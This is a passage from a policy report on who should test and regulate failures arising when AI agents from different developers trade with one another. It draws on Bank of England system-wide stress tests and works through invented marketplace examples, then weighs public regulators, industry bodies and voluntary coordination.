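- **Halts.** It could stop a tool or a type of transaction on every platform for a few hours.
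- **Penalties.** It could set fines according to the harm to others, because the owner of a colluding agent makes a profit where Knight made a loss.

The regulator would also need its own engineers and a secure source of income. A levy on large marketplaces and hosts would meet both needs, as long as the law fixes each company's share and companies cannot withhold payment after a bad report.

Large marketplaces would be a sensible place to start, because their agents have known owners and someone can already stop a sale. Even there, a government would have to decide how much harm justifies the cost. Financial regulators gained many of their powers after highly visible crashes, while agents from different developers have not yet caused a publicly documented failure of that kind. A small regulator with the power to demand records could at least find out how often these agents fail.

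## System-wide stress tests run by central banks

The Bank of England has tested how the reactions of about 50 firms to the same crisis would combine. The firms described what they would do, and the Bank worked out what would happen if they all did it at once. The Bank did not run any of the firms' software, and financial regulators do not make trading firms test their algorithms against one another.

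An ordinary stress test checks whether one bank could survive, say, a deep recession. The tester takes the rest of the market as given, so can fail to notice that a plan works only if nobody else uses it. Suppose ten funds each plan to raise £100 million in a crisis by selling the same bond, and buyers can take £300 million of it a week. Each fund would pass a test on its own, but together they would try to sell £1 billion.

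Central banks had studied such effects before, mostly with computer models that did not involve the firms. The Bank of England's final report on the exercise (2024) explains that those models did not capture complex behaviour in a crisis well.

### Two rounds of answers

The Bank of England launched its first *system-wide exploratory scenario* in June 2023. The participants were banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds, asset managers and clearing houses (which guarantee trades between buyers and sellers). Together they accounted for over 60% of trading in gilts (UK government bonds).

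In November 2023 the Bank gave the firms a hypothetical scenario in which geopolitical tensions push up interest rates around the world, bonds lose value over ten working days, and a mid-sized hedge fund collapses. It supplied daily figures for about 40 market prices and indicators. Gilt yields, for example, rise by 1.15 percentage points, slightly less than in the British bond crisis of 2022.

Funds, insurers and pension schemes modelled their losses day by day and told the Bank how they would respond and why. Banks said how far they would keep lending to these clients and buying bonds from them. All participants also estimated the collateral they would pay to or receive from each other, so the Bank could compare two firms' estimates of the same payment.

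The Bank then added up the answers and estimated what firms outside the sample would do. The combined sales would have pushed corporate bond prices below the level the scenario had assumed. For the second round, in 2024, the Bank therefore lowered those prices in the scenario, made borrowing harder and asked the firms again what they would do. It also told them where they might have misjudged one another.

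### What no firm could see alone

The most important misjudgement was about *repo*, short-term borrowing secured on bonds. More than half of the fund managers counted extra repo as one way to raise urgent cash. Judging by the banks' answers, over a third of those managers had at least one fund to which no participating bank would have lent more. The banks had the money but worried that borrowers might not repay it. A fund could not have found this problem by testing its own plan, because the extra repo depended on the banks' plans.

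The sterling corporate bond market also seized up. Pension schemes, insurers and others wanted to sell within days, but banks would hold only about £4 billion of the bonds, and other buyers needed weeks or months to act. That left about £3 billion of sell orders without a buyer. Lower prices in the second round attracted some buyers, but about £2 billion remained unsold. Many pension schemes were following instructions agreed in advance and would have kept selling however far the price fell, much like the fund's algorithm in the Flash Crash.

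Other results were reassuring. The gilt market withstood the stress, and the Bank found no sign that falling corporate bond prices would set off another large wave of sales.

The exercise had no pass mark, and most of the follow-up was advice and further research. The Bank told firms to prepare for a crisis in which they could not get extra repo. The Pensions Regulator planned to explore better data on what pension schemes intend to sell, so that schemes could see when many of them were relying on the same assets. The Bank was also preparing to lend directly to pension funds and insurers if the gilt market stopped working.

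The results depended on how accurately firms predicted their own behaviour, and the Bank acknowledges that banks might be more cautious in a real crisis. The results also became outdated quickly. They used firms' positions on 31 October 2023, when hedge funds were lending more in the gilt repo market than they borrowed. By the time the report came out 13 months later, hedge funds were net borrowers of around £50 billion. The Bank estimated that if the same shock had struck in October 2024 and banks had cut their repo lending to hedge funds by 10%, the funds might have sold up to £5 billion of extra gilts, more than doubling total gilt sales.

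### Why firms took part

A second exercise, on private equity and private credit, began in December 2025. The Bank of England's *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026) sets out a five-year global recession to which 46 firms will respond. After the first round, the Bank will tell each firm how the others responded as a group and let it change its answers. The Bank expects to publish the final report in 2027.

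Both exercises relied on three conditions that would also matter for AI agents. The first is that most of the firms answer to a financial regulator. The Bank does not seem to have compelled any firm to take part. It "requested" participation in the first exercise (Bank of England, 2023), and the second is voluntary. But a bank that deals with its supervisor every week has good reason to accept such a request. The second exercise also includes asset managers that the Bank does not regulate, such as Apollo and KKR, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald (2026). They may have joined partly to learn how the rest of the market would behave.

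The second condition is confidentiality. A fund would be unlikely to tell its competitors which bonds it would sell first in a crisis. The Bank publishes nothing about individual firms, and it removed the numbers from the axes of one chart so that readers could not identify any firm.

Finally, somebody who knows the market has to combine the answers. Bank staff corrected inconsistent submissions, estimated how missing firms would behave and decided how the scenario should change between rounds.

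AI developers have no comparable supervisor. An AI safety institute could probably still keep developers' answers confidential and combine them, since developers already trust some institutes with unreleased models. But it would need to hire people who understand the relevant market.

### Five developers and a false price

A similar exercise for AI agents could start with a false price. Suppose agents from five developers buy one standard model of server in an online marketplace. On a normal day, each developer's agents order 200 servers at $10,000 each. The agents all use the same price feed, which one morning wrongly reports a price of $12,000.

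The organiser shows the false price to each developer's agents separately and records their orders. It then adds up the orders and uses the total to recalculate the marketplace price. In this invented market, every 20 orders above the usual 1,000 raise the price by 1%. In the second round, the agents see both the new marketplace price and the false one.

| Developer | Round 1: sellers ask $10,000 | Round 2: sellers ask $11,000 |
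|---|---|---|
| A | 400 orders, to get ahead of further rises | 400 |
| B | 350 orders, for the same reason | 350 |
| C | 200 orders, after checking sellers' offers and ignoring the feed | 400, because the offers now confirm a rise |
| D | 100 orders, to wait for a lower price | 100 |
| E | 150 orders, because people must approve each one and some hesitate | 250, because people see the offers rising |
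| Total orders | 1,200 | 1,500 |
| Resulting price | $11,000 | $12,500 |

Developer C would have been pleased with its agents if it had tested them alone. They checked the feed against real offers and bought the usual number of servers. In the second round the same check misled them, because A's and B's agents had already pushed up the offers. The price ended up higher than the false price that set off the increase.

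The organiser can then test possible fixes. If A's and B's agents had stuck to their usual orders, the first-round total would have been 850 and the price would have fallen, so C's and E's agents would have had no reason to buy more. If the only change had been that C's agents checked the manufacturer's list price instead, the second-round price would still have reached $11,500. It would therefore make sense to start with A and B.

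Two rounds may not be enough to show where the price settles. In a simpler version of this market, each developer's agents place five extra orders for every 1% by which the price has risen. Those five orders raise the price by another 0.25%, which brings in more orders, and so on. If *n* developers' agents behave this way, an initial rise of 1% eventually grows to

1% ÷ (1 − 0.25*n*)

as long as *n* is below four. With one developer the price settles about 1.3% higher, with two 2% higher and with three 4% higher. With four, it keeps rising until buyers run out of money. Each developer could show that its own agents are stable, and a fourth developer could still destabilise the market by joining it.

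For some shocks, developers could fill in a questionnaire instead of submitting their agents. Suppose all five developers' agents use the same online tool to check suppliers' identities, and the tool fails. Each developer reports that its agents would switch to the same backup and send it 300 requests a minute. The backup can handle 1,000, so each plan would work on its own, but together the agents would send 1,500. This is the same kind of mistake as the funds' reliance on repo.

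### Running agents instead of asking firms

Agents are easier to test than banks because the organiser can run them and watch what they do. It can repeat a crisis thousands of times, change its size and continue each run until the price settles. The Bank's first exercise took 17 months from launch to final report. An exercise with agents might take days once the organiser had the agents and a working model of the market.

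It would also avoid some of the difficulties of a joint test, because each agent would see only prices and other market conditions, not messages from a rival developer's model. The work would grow more slowly as developers join. In the earlier example of eight developers with three versions each, the organiser would run 24 agents in each round instead of 252 pairs.

This method suits failures in which agents react to the same signal or to one another's prices. Over many rounds, it might also reveal tacit collusion between the heater sellers' agents, since they exchange no messages. It would not find the misread deadline, which arises only when two agents agree on an order.

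The result also depends on the organiser's model of the market. If raising the server price by 1% took 40 extra orders, the first round would end at $10,500, and C's agents might not react. The organiser would have to try several plausible values for the number of orders and report how much the result changed.

In other ways agents are harder to test than banks. Hedge funds changed their positions within a year, but developers may replace their agents every three months. An exercise as slow as the Bank's would therefore describe agents that nobody uses any more. Deployers' instructions also change how agents react, so the organiser would need a sample of real settings from deployers or the companies that host their agents.

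No one knows the whole population of agents, either. The Bank could scale up its results because it knew roughly how much of each market its participants covered. If agents from five developers place 200 extra orders in a test, the estimated total for the market is about 250 if those developers supply 80% of its agents, but 500 if they supply 40%. These estimates also assume that the untested agents behave like the tested ones, and the least careful developers may be the least likely to take part.

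### Parliament's call for AI stress tests

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates firms' conduct, to run AI-specific stress tests, according to Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026). The committee accused the authorities of a "wait and see" approach. FStech's *Treasury Committee demands AI stress tests as finance sector risks crisis* reports that the committee was concerned about *herding*, in which AI trading systems act alike in a shock. The Bank's own Financial Policy Committee had raised the same concern in 2025.

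The Bank rejected the criticism in a letter that the committee published in April. According to CNA's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*, the Bank said it was already using scenario analysis and simulations, and was working with other countries' authorities on how AI agents might affect trading. The tests would focus on herding. Earlier that month, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee had said that firms were not yet using advanced AI in ways that threatened the whole system.

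The FCA said in October that firms must stress-test their AI systems, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). These tests could help a firm find faults in its own agents, but not predict how those agents would react alongside a competitor's. The same article describes a survey by the Bank and the FCA in which 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed agents. Most of these agents supported decisions that people made and carried out, so herding by agents is probably still a limited danger.

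The authorities have planned other tests that involve AI, but none is known to test interactions between agents. The private markets scenario includes a fall in the value of AI companies, which tests AI as an investment. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank will add threats from advanced AI to its 2027 operational resilience test, which examines how firms would cope with cyberattacks and disrupted services. The Bank was also considering a test of AI's effects on the whole financial system for its next system-wide exercise but had not decided by October, according to a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal, *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026).

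No authority appears to have published a test in which several firms' AI agents respond to the same shock. The Bank's simulations of herding may come closest, but it is unclear whether they include any agent that a firm uses.

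## Dividing the assessment among several owners

Each candidate has some, but not all, of the access, authority and incentives that the assessment needs. In the table, market regulators include central banks.

| Candidate | Access now | Authority now | Incentives now | Change it needs most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety institutes | Developers' models, sometimes before release, but not live traffic | Mostly none, though the European Commission can act against single providers | No sales to protect, but they need developers' goodwill and focus on catastrophes | A legal right to run rivals' agents together |
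| Platform operators | Both sides' messages and deals on their own platform | Can admit or suspend agents there | Lose customers over visible errors, but can earn more when prices are too high | An outside auditor that they cannot dismiss |
| Standards bodies and certifiers | Whatever applicants submit | Can refuse a certificate, which matters only if someone requires it | No commission, but large companies dominate committees and clients pay auditors | A written joint test that marketplaces or laws require |
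| Insurers | Their own clients' settings, logs and claims | Can refuse cover or attach conditions | Pay for insured losses, but can exclude shared failures more cheaply than test for them | Pooled claims records that describe both agents |
| Market regulators | Extensive records and firms' plans in finance, but little elsewhere | Can fine and suspend financial firms | No sales to protect, but tend to gain powers only after a crisis | A mandate over agent markets that includes joint tests |

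### A rule for dividing the work

A sensible rule is to assign each step to the body that can do it most cheaply and has the least to gain from a false result, and to make one body accountable for the whole assessment.

The body that can do a step of the assessment at the lowest cost sometimes has the most to gain from a false result. A marketplace's operator, for example, can monitor prices at the lowest cost, but high prices may increase its commission. In that case it is better to split the step. Suppose monitoring would cost the operator $100,000 a year and an outsider $400,000 (invented figures, like the others in this section). The operator could do the monitoring while an outsider repeated a random 5% of it for about $20,000. This would keep most of the saving and make it risky for the operator to report a false result.

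The part of the rule about cost comes from the economics of accident law. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), Guido Calabresi argued that the law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way to do this is to make the *least-cost avoider*, the party that can prevent an accident most cheaply, pay when it happens. Suppose late servers cost buyers $500,000 a year. The marketplace could prevent this for $50,000 by relabelling a field on its order form, while the developer of the selling agents would need $150,000 to change its product. If the marketplace is liable for the loss, it will spend the $50,000.

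A court may not know who the least-cost avoider is. Calabresi suggested that it could then put the cost of an accident on whoever can most easily pay somebody else to prevent it. A marketplace often fits that description because it already has a contract with every participant.

Unlike a party that pays for accidents, a tester usually loses nothing when it misses a failure, so the rule also has to consider who gains from a false result.

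Goemans and colleagues apply similar reasoning to products that companies build on AI models. When such a product is much more capable than the model, they consider the product's provider "best placed to take at least some responsibility" for managing the risk. They add that it is hard to pick out the relevant providers from the many.

The least-cost avoider principle runs into trouble when no party can prevent the harm alone. Suppose the late servers stop only if developer A's buying agents fill in a new date field and developer C's selling agents read it. Each change costs $60,000 and neither works without the other. If the law splits the $500,000 loss equally, the developers face these costs:

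| | C makes the change | C does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **A makes the change** | A pays $60,000, C pays $60,000 | A pays $310,000, C pays $250,000 |
| **A does nothing** | A pays $250,000, C pays $310,000 | A pays $250,000, C pays $250,000 |

Each developer will make the change if it expects the other to, but not otherwise. Two developers could probably settle this by talking to each other. With dozens of them, somebody has to order all the changes at once or refuse to list agents that lack them.

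### A misread delivery date in a marketplace

Suppose companies buy servers in an online marketplace through agents from developers A and B, while the suppliers all use agents from developer C. The order form has a "deadline" field. A's agents enter the date by which the servers should arrive. B's agents enter the date by which the servers should leave the warehouse, and C's agents read the field that way too. B's customers therefore get their servers when they expect them, while A's customers get theirs about five days late.

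The error then spreads. When servers fail to arrive on time, A's agents sometimes assume that the order has failed and place another. If A's agents place 1,000 orders a month and 30% of late orders lead to a replacement, which also arrives late, the total grows to

1,000 ÷ (1 − 0.3) ≈ 1,429

About 429 of those orders are unwanted. They use up the suppliers' stock, so B's customers also start to wait, even though their agents misunderstood nothing.

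The table applies the rule to divide the seven steps of a joint test among the owners. It assumes that a market regulator with power over the marketplace is responsible for the whole test, although no such regulator exists yet.

| Step | Owner | Information handed on | If the handover fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the scenario | Regulator, from the operator's data | Which agents meet, and how often they reorder | The test ends when a deal closes and never reaches the late delivery |
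| Obtain the agents | Regulator | Exact versions, with the settings in live use | The institute tests a default agent that no supplier uses |
| Run the test | AI safety institute | Logs from every side | The auditor sees the orders but not how each agent read the date |
| Judge the outcome | An auditor that the regulator assigns | Failed runs, with faults in the test software removed | The institute spends its time on software faults |
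| Find the cause | AI safety institute | Which combinations fail, and why | A and C blame each other, and the regulator orders the wrong repair |
| Assign the repair | Regulator | A dated order to developers, suppliers and the operator | C repairs its agent, but suppliers keep using the old version |
| Retest and monitor | Operator, with insurers' claims as a check | New versions, reorders and claims | The error returns and nobody connects it with the earlier one |

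The regulator uses the operator's data to choose the scenario. The operator could choose it more easily, but it earns commission on the 429 unwanted orders unless customers return the servers. An auditor judges the institute's runs because the institute built the test environment and might be slow to find faults in it.

To obtain the agents, the regulator should send its demand to deployers as well as developers, since each holds some of the settings.

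The auditor also needs a definition of "deadline" to judge against, which a standards body would supply. Suppose the body defines it as the date by which the servers must arrive. C's agents would then have to change, but so would B's, which have caused no trouble so far. If only C's changed, B's customers would receive servers about five days before they expected them. It would probably be easier for the operator to replace "deadline" with two fields, "leaves warehouse by" and "arrives by". The institute would still have to check that all three developers' agents fill in and read the new fields correctly.

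The assessment can fail at any of the seven handovers, including the last, when the regulator learns what to test next. If each handover works 95% of the time, independently of the others, all seven work only about 70% of the time. If the regulator checks every handover and catches half of the failures, that figure rises to about 84%. This risk is the main practical reason to make one body answerable for the whole assessment, since the institute, the auditor and the operator could each do their own work well without noticing that a file never arrived.

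### The same order on the open web

Now suppose there is no marketplace. A's buying agent finds a supplier's agent through a website or a public list of agents, and the two agree on a sale directly. Agents can also create such meeting places themselves. Reid and colleagues describe the AI Village, a long-running experiment in which agents built a public code repository as a contact point for outside agents and added themselves to agent registries.

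| Step | Who could do part of it | What has no owner |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the scenario | Each company, from its own agents' dealings | A view of which agents meet across the web |
| Obtain the agents | A regulator, from developers and hosts it can reach | Agents that unknown people run on their own computers |
| Run the test | An AI safety institute | Nothing, once the institute has the agents |
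| Judge the outcome | A court, if someone sues | A definition that binds both sides before they trade |
| Find the cause | An AI safety institute, for the agents it has | The other side's records when its owner is unknown |
| Assign the repair | A regulator, for companies within its reach | Repairs by unknown or distant owners |
| Retest and monitor | Companies that pool their incident reports | Continuous monitoring of the whole population |

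Running the test is the only part of the assessment that has a full owner. In the marketplace, the operator could see that A's agents kept reordering. But on the open web, each buyer sees a few late deliveries, each supplier sees a few returned servers, and nobody can combine these observations. Reid and colleagues suggest that companies could pool what they see and infer the rest statistically, but these methods are at an early stage and it isn't settled who would run them.

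Mistakes are also harder to tell from fraud. If the servers never come, the supplier's agent may have misread the order or may never have had any servers. Agents do not seem good at spotting deception. In WOLF, a benchmark that Reid and colleagues cite, agents play the party game Werewolf, in which a hidden adversary tries to fool the group. The deceivers won 70% of the games, although the game is roughly even for competent human players.

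Reputation scores could replace some of the monitoring, but only if they reflect bad experiences. Reid and colleagues warn that language models give too much weight to praise when summarising agents' reports about one another. A supplier that often delivers late could therefore keep a good score.

A regulator could still reduce the harm by focusing on large developers and hosts, whose agents probably take part in many of these deals. It could require those agents to restate the arrival date before committing to an order. The rule would protect a buyer even when the supplier's agent is unknown, as long as that agent answers honestly.

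### A lead public body

A single public body could answer for all of the work and commission the others, as the regulator does in the marketplace example. Governments already have proposals for public bodies with broad powers over AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei wants an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block a model's release immediately. In Britain, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has called for a single, independent oversight body with a legal basis, according to the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*. Amodei's agency would judge each model's release, and the committee was responding to problems such as deepfakes and the misuse of biometric data, so either body would need a wider remit to assess interactions.

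A lead public body has the great advantage of not having to wait for rivals to agree. It could order companies A, B and C to take part in the same test, choose the auditor, and have everyone use one set of results, so that companies would not pay twice for the same runs.

Several authors have described how a public body might share the work. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) proposes a division for AI in finance. Firms would run controls on their own models, regulators would run software agents that look for system-wide risks in anonymised data from many firms, and independent auditors would check the results. The regulators' agents would suit the procurement case, because a pattern of reorders shows up only in combined data. Each party would presumably pay for the systems it runs.

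*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes that governments require companies to buy regulatory services from private regulators. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) builds on this idea. In its version, a government body would license private organisations, review their licences periodically and leave them largely free to decide how to set standards and audit companies. Competition between these organisations is meant to produce better methods of regulation.

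Interactions between agents fit this market poorly. If eight developers split evenly between two private regulators, 12 of the 28 pairs of developers would share a regulator and 16 would not. The two regulators could both test those 16 pairs, which would duplicate the work, or each could leave them to the other. A developer, as the paying customer, could also choose the more lenient regulator. The government would have to assign each of the 16 pairs to one regulator and set the fee.

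Critics also doubt that governments know enough about AI. Fiona Phillips, a lawyer quoted by the International Bar Association, sees an imbalance of power because governments lack the developers' technical expertise. A public body can solve part of this problem by commissioning others to do the testing, but it still needs enough engineers to recognise a bad test.

The more serious weakness of a lead public body is that its powers mostly apply only within its own country. Suppose the buyer is in Germany, the marketplace is American and the supplier's agent runs in Singapore. Three governments could each order a test and reach different conclusions about who has to change. Reid and colleagues point to aviation, where a flight from Sydney to Singapore involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems but is routine because both countries follow rules from the International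 Civil Aviation Organization. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an international agency for advanced AI that would set standards, monitor and inspect, and promote shared research and access.

Such an agency might take many years to create. Governments could first agree to accept one another's joint-test results from laboratories that meet a common standard. Taxes or a levy on developers and marketplaces could pay for the lead body.

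### An industry body under public supervision

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American brokers, is a non-profit funded by those brokers. Such self-regulatory organisations can investigate members, penalise them and exclude them from the market (Cato Institute, 2026). Most brokers cannot practically operate without FINRA membership. The Securities and Exchange Commission oversees FINRA and must approve its rules.

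Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI in July 2026 in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Leading AI companies would fund it, according to Fortune (2026), and the private sector would supply most of the computing and technical staff, according to SiliconANGLE. *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering such a body that month.

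Under Hassabis's plan, developers would submit each model up to 30 days before release. Submission would be voluntary at first and later a condition of releasing a model in the United States. A joint test could fit into those 30 days. In the earlier example of eight developers, a new version needs 63,000 runs per scenario, or 2,100 a day for 30 days. If each developer released four versions a year, two or three versions in total would usually be under review at once. The testers would have to decide whether to pair a new model with its rivals' current versions or with their next ones.

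The best case for an industry body is that it could combine money, expertise and authority over competitors. *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI*, in Lawfare, argues that industry funding would let such a body pay market wages, which governments often cannot. The body could also require every member to lend its agents for swaps, and change its rules faster than a government department. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) also argues that advanced AI moves too fast for ordinary federal rulemaking.

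However, the companies under test would be paying for the tests. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare this to credit-rating agencies collecting fees from the issuers they rated, a model that lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They also note a concern that, although FINRA's board must have more public members than industry members, the public members' own conflicts of interest can gradually shift the board's priorities. *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model* replies that AI companies already influence policy through opaque lobbying, and that a formal process with outside parties would at least be more visible. That is a fair point, but visibility would not stop members from choosing easy tests.

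An industry body could also protect its largest members from competition. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, Steele (2026) warns against locking in a system that benefits a few incumbents, and argues that self-regulation can only be part of the answer. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, objects to a small group of companies setting the rules for everyone.

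Competition law limits what such a body can do without new legislation. Le360's *OpenAI, Anthropic et Google travaillent à un régulateur de l’IA* (2026) reports that the industry would need a law partly to avoid accusations of running a cartel. *Governing AI Without Agencies* also treats competition law as the main constraint on industry self-regulation. If A and B kept C's agent off the market, C could call it a boycott, as with joint suspensions by marketplaces. A test for tacit collusion would be even riskier because it would put rival sellers' pricing instructions in one place, so public staff should probably run it.

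The law would also have to settle who is accountable. Fortune notes that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to a self-regulatory organisation and oversee it, but the SEC's expertise is in securities. The Cato Institute argues that power in finance has gradually moved from the private bodies to the SEC, which increasingly determines the rules and reviews decisions. If the same happened with AI, the industry body and its supervisor could each blame the other for a missed failure.

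Hassabis's body would also leave out much of the procurement case. Its testers would look for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities, and its rules would apply to developers of the most advanced models. To cover the rest of the case, it would need to test for ordinary commercial errors and admit marketplaces and hosts as members. Foreign governments might not accept its results. Nguyen and colleagues expect allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to let an American industry-funded body judge international standards.

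*Wall Street as Community of Fate* proposes going further than FINRA by making the financial industry directly responsible for protecting the public from crises. An AI industry body could take on similar responsibility through a common fund that compensates victims when no single company was at fault. Members would then lose money when they missed a shared failure, so they would have more reason to test for such failures.

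### Voluntary coordination

Companies could start testing together now, without a new law. Goemans and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI have already collaborated on alignment evaluations. In 2025, each company ran its own tests on the other's models. Running the two companies' agents in one simulated marketplace would be a modest further step. Goemans and colleagues suggest that partnerships studying the effects of widespread AI use may also need economists, social scientists and platform companies.

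Voluntary coordination can also cross borders easily, since a German buyer, an American marketplace and a Singaporean supplier can sign one testing agreement without waiting for a treaty between their governments. City Journal's *A Roadmap for Sensible AI Regulation* considers self-regulation the best prospect for sensible rules, because the companies that create the technology understand it best.

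A company can stay out, and the companies that profit from a failure have the most reason to stay out. City Journal quotes the law professor Aram Gavoor, who says that companies govern themselves "in part to stave off federal or state intervention". That motive weakens when intervention looks unlikely. According to Le360, President Trump and several of his allies repeated in September 2026, after Amodei called for a slowdown, that they did not want to constrain the industry.

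Without a lead body, companies may also repeat one another's work. If each of eight developers tests its agents against the other seven, each of the 28 pairs is tested twice, and the annual cost for one scenario rises from the earlier $10 million to $20 million. Some duplication helps because a second laboratory can catch the first one's mistakes, but repeating a random tenth of the runs would provide much of that benefit for $1 million a year.

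The agents may not be able to join the same test. Reid and colleagues warn that vendors such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google could adopt different standards, or implement the same one differently.

In a voluntary group, members pay their own costs and whatever share of the joint costs they agree to. A foundation or a government could pay for the test environment, which would make joining cheaper, but companies would still fear having their failures published.

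### Whose money pays for which part

Nguyen and colleagues propose separating three functions structurally and financially from the start: writing safety specifications, building test infrastructure and carrying out evaluations. Only neutral funders outside the industry would pay for the specifications. Companies would pay for shared test infrastructure, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering consortium that runs AI benchmarks.

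This separation could work under any of the three arrangements. In the procurement case, taxpayers or a foundation would pay the standards body to define "deadline", while the developers and the marketplace would pay for the copy of the marketplace and the computing. The companies could then make the tests cheaper or faster, but could not use their money to influence what counts as a failure. A developer that pays for the test environment could still favour scenarios its own agents handle well, so the answerable body should choose the scenarios.

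The companies would still have to divide their part of the bill. An equal share of $1.25 million could drive a small developer out of the market. If developers pay in proportion to their agents' deals, one with 1% of the deals pays $100,000 of the $10 million. If that developer is a newcomer whose tests cost $360,000, the larger developers cover the remaining $260,000. They may resent subsidising a competitor, and in a voluntary group they could refuse. A public body could make proportional payment a condition of selling agents in its market, and an industry body could do the same if the law made membership compulsory.
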